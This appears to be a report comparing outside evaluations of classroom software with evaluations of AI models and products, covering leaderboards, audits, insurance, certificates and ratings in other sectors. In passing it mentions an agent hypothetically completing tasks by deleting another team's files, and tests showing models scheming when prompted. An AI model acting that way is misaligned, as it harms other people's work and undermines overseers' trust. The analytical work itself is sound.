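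Other insurers avoid the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion requires no testing, but it may lead a company to seek separate cover from an insurer that does test. Insurers also rely on records of past losses to set prices, and those records are limited for AI agents. No insurer could cover the full losses from the catastrophes that the state laws describe, so premiums are a better check on everyday failures.

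Certificates are more common than insurance tests, but buyers can easily misread them. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. An accredited auditor checks that an organisation has procedures for managing AI, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks, but does not measure whether a particular product is accurate. A company could therefore hold the certificate while selling a mediocre sepsis alarm or a maths tutor that had never been in a trial.

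Some large customers have written AI certification into their purchasing terms. Microsoft, for example, asks some suppliers that use AI in their services for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. No published survey appears to show how many contracts name an outside test of the product itself, set a minimum score, and let the customer cancel if a later version scores below it.

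## Where the comparison between edtech and AI holds

The six steps that lead from a school trial to a purchase also apply to outside tests of AI, but AI customers can buy either a general model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, or a product, such as a maths tutor, that another company has built on a model. Outside evaluators know much more about the models than about the products.

| Step | Classroom software | AI models | Products built on AI |
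|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Somebody tests it | Few independent trials, at around £500,000 each in England | Several outside bodies test the leading models | Few outside tests; vendors mostly describe their own |
| 2. The result is informative | 40 percent of large trials were not | Large gaps between models are clear, small ones are not | Often unknown, because vendors publish few numbers |
| 3. Somebody reviews it | A federal clearinghouse, with no eligible study for half its entries | Leaderboards and trackers, with no common standard | Certificates, mostly for procedures |
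| 4. The buyer hears in time | Results could arrive years late | Scores appear at or soon after release, audits weeks or months later | Depends on the vendor |
| 5. The buyer gives it weight | Less than to pilots and colleagues | Customers use high-ranked models most, for unknown reasons | Agencies lean on certificates and conversations |
| 6. It affects renewal | Rarely | Possible, because switching can be easy | Harder if the product is part of a larger system |

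### Where the two markets are alike

Small public bodies buy AI much as school districts buy software. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

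Twenty-one of the 39 FactSheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Other vendors gave a figure but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none reported results on a public dataset. Vendors and agencies both acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. Agencies therefore often relied on security certificates and ISO standards, which do not test the product.

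Vendors filled in these forms voluntarily and often in public, and many saw the FactSheet as advertising, so they may tell a serious customer more in private. But a coalition of more than 600 public bodies asked for performance results and mostly did not get them, which suggests that asking isn't enough. Classroom software vendors faced a similarly loose request, and they qualified for the lowest federal evidence tier with a planned study.

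It is less clear whether AI buyers rely on pilots and colleagues as heavily as districts do. The people Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed valued the FactSheet partly as the start of a long working relationship, in which the vendor would explain more during talks or a pilot. Talks and pilots can help a buyer judge whether a vendor is honest and helpful, but they are unlikely to reveal rare failures.

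Selective publication occurs in both markets. Chatbot Arena, later called LM Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which analyses 2 million of these contests, examines an undisclosed policy that let developers test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. A software vendor benefits in the same way if it runs several studies and publishes only the most flattering one.

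The top score in a ranking can be too high even if nobody hides any results. If ten models each have an even chance of solving any of 500 tasks, each has a true score of 50 percent, but the highest score among them will average about 53.4 percent through luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. It advises firms to allow for both the inflated top score and the uncertain order, and benchmark designers to use more tasks.

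Both kinds of product also change faster than evaluators can assess them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change the model or the software around it. They want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Trials of classroom software had no such rule, even when the products they described were several years old.

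### What is different about AI

Speed is the most obvious difference between edtech and AI evaluations. A school trial can take years, while an evaluator can benchmark a new model in days and repeat the test for the next version. But a school buying an AI tutor wants to know whether pupils will learn more, and finding out still takes weeks or months of lessons and a comparison group.

Buyers can also see how well AI does some jobs. A programmer who asks a model to fix a bug can often find out within minutes whether the program now runs, but a teacher watching pupils use maths software can't see what they would have learned without it. Whether buyers can see the results probably matters more than speed, and it depends more on the job than on the technology. Coding and translation give quick feedback, while tutoring, hiring and medical warnings often don't, because nobody sees how a pupil would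 have done without the tutor or how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. Judging an AI tutor is therefore more like judging an old reading program than judging an AI coding assistant.

Quick feedback helps buyers more than it helps outside evaluators, because a company that can judge a model on its own work needs other people's scores less.

The number of sellers differs too. A few companies make most of the leading AI models, so an evaluator can test nearly all of them, which nobody could do for the thousands of digital tools that schools use. Some of the best data come from OpenRouter, which gives software developers a single connection to hundreds of models. In April 2025, *Demand for LLMs* (2025) described the platform as dominated by a few models and a few apps.

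Use has spread out since. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, calculated the "effective number" of developers on OpenRouter:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared market shares)

The effective number of developers is 2 when two developers each have half the market, and about 1.5 when one has 80 percent and the other 20 percent. On OpenRouter, the effective number rose 2.7-fold for developers and 2.4-fold for models between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter handles only part of AI use, and its customers can switch models unusually easily, so the wider market may be more concentrated.

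Raman and colleagues also found that customers mostly used models that ranked well. Models within 150 points of the LM Arena leader accounted for 70 percent of the use they could match to a ranking. That is a generous cutoff, because on the usual scale the leader would win about seven in ten votes against a model 150 points behind. The study does not show that anybody chose a model because of its rank. Customers may have found the good models by trying them, and some traffic went through software that picks a model automatically.

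Rankings may also become less useful as models get closer in performance. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top-ranked model and the tenth shrank by 53 percent, and the gap between the top-ranked model and the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. When many models are similarly good, price and fit are reasonable grounds for choosing, as they often were for schools.

A developer can hold back a model, which affects every potential customer. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Such findings can matter even if no buyer hears of them. School software had no real equivalent, because outside researchers mostly tested products that were already on sale.

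### Ratings of cars, hospitals and nursing homes

Other sectors have had outside ratings for decades, and their record helps show whether edtech is an unusually weak case. Cars are one of the more encouraging examples. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that American insurers set up, crash-tests new cars and gives the best ones an award. It changes the criteria from year to year, so a car with the same test results may win in one year and not in another.

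Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used those changes to separate the effect of the award from the effect of being a safe car. From new vehicle registrations in Texas between 2014 and 2019, they estimated that an award raised demand for a model by 11 percent, which would increase an average model's market share from 0.60 to 0.66 percent. Part of the effect probably came from dealers and manufacturers advertising the award. The institute's survey of dealers, reported in IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, also suggests that ratings affect sales, which rose 14 percent for the Subaru Forester and fell 2 percent for the Jeep Patriot. But the survey is much weaker evidence than the Texas data because the institute issues the ratings.

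Hospital rankings have also influenced where customers go. Pope (2008) found in *Reacting to Rankings* that a hospital department that rose one place in the yearly *US News and World Report* lists gained about 1 percent more non-emergency patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older people. Emergency patients, who have little choice of hospital, did not respond, and non-emergency numbers did not shift in the year before a change in rank. Both results make it more likely that the ranking itself caused the shift, though it may have influenced the doctors who refer patients rather than the patients themselves.

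The magazine said that death rates made up a third of each score. Pope found that hospitals' reputations among doctors explained over 95 percent of the variation in the scores, and death rates less than 1 percent. Patients and their doctors were therefore relying on something close to a poll of doctors, much like a school district that phones neighbouring districts for their opinions.

The simplicity of a rating can matter a good deal. Medicare had published detailed quality data on nursing homes since 2002, with little effect on where people went. In December 2008 it began to condense the data into ratings of one to five stars. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, examined 2.3 million admissions to more than 16,000 homes. One-star homes lost 8 percent of their market share and five-star homes gained 6.4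 percent, while the shares of homes in between changed little. The detailed data stayed on the same website, so the summary probably made the difference.

These successes may not be typical. For Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues (2018) collected 12 studies of what happens when health systems publish performance data. They concluded, with low certainty, that publication may make little or no difference to the care that patients choose. They found no evidence on organisations that buy care. That gap matters here because a school district or a company, unlike a patient or a driver acting alone, needs a committee, a budget and a contract.

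Ratings also affect sellers, for better and worse. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) reports that carmakers redesigned unusually many models in 1995, the year the insurers' institute began its frontal crash tests. A carmaker can't easily do well in a crash test without building a stronger car. The paper's estimates imply that the better designs cut driver deaths in head-on collisions by 10 percent between 1991 and 2011, a fifth of the total fall.

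Health providers found easier ways to score well. *Claims-Based vs Agency-Reported Patient Outcomes Among Home Health Agencies, 2013-2019* found that after American home health agencies began to receive star ratings, the share of patients they reported as walking better jumped by about 3 percentage points, but insurance claims showed that hospital admissions among their patients began to rise faster. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that report cards on heart surgery led to worse results for sicker patients, at least in the short run. Pope attributes the harm to how providers selected patients.

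AI developers may respond to rankings too. Raman and colleagues found that when a developer was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category such as coding, its next release improved by 4.8 points more in that category. They do not claim that rankings caused this. If rankings did contribute, customers benefit only to the extent that the votes behind them reflect real quality.

On this evidence, edtech evaluations were among those that affected sales least, but even successful ratings shifted a product's sales by only around a tenth or less. Ratings seem to have worked best when they had a simple score, wide coverage and sellers who advertised good results. School trials usually had only the advertising, at most. EdReports' textbook ratings had all three and were associated with only a small gain in market share.

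### Usefulness to the buyer and harm to others

A crash-test award shows buyers how well a car protects the people inside it. Each test simulates a collision with a car of equal weight, so the rating does not reflect the danger the car poses to others. Duong and Scott cite studies that found an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of a death in the other car by as much as 47 percent.

Duong and Scott then worked out what would happen if ratings counted a car's weight as a safety feature, which would describe the buyer's own risk more accurately. Buyers would choose heavier cars, and whenever the average car gained 100 pounds, they would want another 7. The immediate cost to other people would be up to $215 million in traffic deaths. A rating that serves the buyer better can therefore leave everyone else worse off. Similarly, a test of AI agents that scores only finished tasks could favour an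 agent that finishes by deleting another team's files.

Predictions about AI evaluations should therefore distinguish tests of usefulness from tests of harm. A buyer has its own reason to care whether a system is useful, and will pay something to find out. It has much less reason to pay for tests of harms to people outside the contract.

Suppose a company's AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that would cost the company $200,000 and other people $10 million. A $20,000 test would help the company choose a system with half that risk.

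| | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Other people | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The test would save $51,000 in total, but the company would spend $20,000 on it and save only $1,000 itself. If a court or an insurer made the company bear half of the losses that fall on others, it would save $26,000 and have reason to pay for the test, even if it were no better informed.

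The FactSheets fit this account. Several vendors answered the question about performance by describing business benefits. One reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. The vendors rarely included tests that might reveal limitations or harms. One city finance specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem.

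### The case that AI evaluations will constrain buyers more

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest argument that outside assessments will influence AI buyers. They want auditors to check the leading developers' safety and security, using deep access to private information. They argue first that one good audit would spare thousands of customers from examining the same model themselves, which would most help buyers with little expertise.

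They then argue that audits would protect buyers legally. Nobody yet knows what courts will regard as reasonable care in using AI, so a company may later look negligent for a decision that seemed sensible. Choosing an audited model would help it show that it took care. Insurers could also offer better terms to businesses that used audited models. Audits would help careful developers compete for contracts, whereas at present a careless rival can make the same promises at lower cost.

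The school record is evidence against the first point, because the What Works Clearinghouse also offered free shared assessments and few districts relied on it heavily. The points about courts and insurers are stronger because schools faced little pressure from either. A weak maths program rarely leads to a lawsuit, so a district had little need to prove that it had chosen carefully.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain from more demand for audits, but they acknowledge the limits of the market. Some developers hardly sell to businesses, others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, and buyers may ignore harms that have no price. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require audits before they buy AI for areas such as health and defence, though they recognise that this would not reach developers that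 sell nothing to governments.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that if governments in the Global South required independent evaluations and proper incident reports whenever they bought a major system, each purchase would create work for local evaluators. It also predicts that purchasing rules would survive changes of government better than separate AI laws.

### The case that they will not

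In his blog post *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht expects commercial demand to support tests for a narrow range of capabilities and risks. He says tests for larger dangers need political support, through rules or grants. He worries most that developers publish alarming results and then release the model anyway. Each time no harm follows, officials and the public learn that they can ignore such findings, and opponents of regulation can point to the earlier false alarms.

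Leicht also thinks evaluation results are too easy to interpret in opposite ways. If a test shows that a model will scheme when prompted to, worried readers see a dangerous ability and sceptics see a model following instructions. He would like evaluators, or a neutral body, to attach a plain recommendation to each result, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. Five-star ratings do something similar for nursing homes.

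Part of Leicht's argument is out of date. He wrote when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and before the European Commission gained the power to order a model's withdrawal. But neither is yet an example of an outside test stopping a release.

Evidence from buyers gives further reason to doubt that evaluations will shape AI purchases. Local governments accepted certificates in place of results, few New York City employers published bias audits of their hiring software, and organisations tend to keep the systems they already use.

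Leicht agrees with Brundage and colleagues that customers will pay for some testing, but that customer demand won't cover the largest risks. They disagree about how far insurers, courts and public purchasers can fill the gap. The school record particularly supports Leicht's point that publishing a finding does little when nobody has to act on it. It is a poorer guide to the effects of liability and insurance, which had little influence on classroom software.

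### Conditional predictions

These predictions follow from the comparison. Each depends mainly on one of the six steps, or on a way round some of them.

1. If evaluators turn their results into a simple score that covers nearly all the leading models, a good score will raise a model's sales by a few percent, and perhaps by as much as a tenth. This depends on step 3, the review. The estimate comes from individuals choosing cars and nursing homes, so it may be too high for organisations.

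2. If the gaps between leading models keep narrowing, rankings of general ability will matter less to buyers, and price and fit will matter more. This depends on step 2, because a test has to be able to tell the models apart.

3. Where buyers can't see the benefit for themselves, as with tutoring, AI products will follow the same path as older classroom software, however well the underlying models score. Pilots and references will decide most sales unless somebody pays for trials of the products. This depends on step 1.

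4. Tests of harm to outsiders will seldom change a purchase unless a law, a court, an insurer or a purchasing rule makes the buyer bear some of the cost. This depends on step 5, the weight that a buyer gives to a finding. It is the prediction that the school record and the car ratings support best.

5. If large public buyers refuse products without independent results, vendors will commission tests, since publishers revised their reading programs when states required phonics. If buyers accept any document that mentions evaluation, vendors will mostly supply documents. This also depends on step 5, and it feeds back into step 1.

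6. A bad result published after release will move customers who can change models with little effort, such as those who use OpenRouter. It will move few customers whose AI came as part of a larger system. This depends on step 6.

7. An outside finding will have its largest effect when it reaches a developer before release, because it can then skip the buyer altogether. That requires early access for the evaluator, as well as a developer willing to wait or a government able to make it wait. A finding that the safety evidence is merely inadequate will probably delay a release only if a rule puts the burden of proof on the developer.
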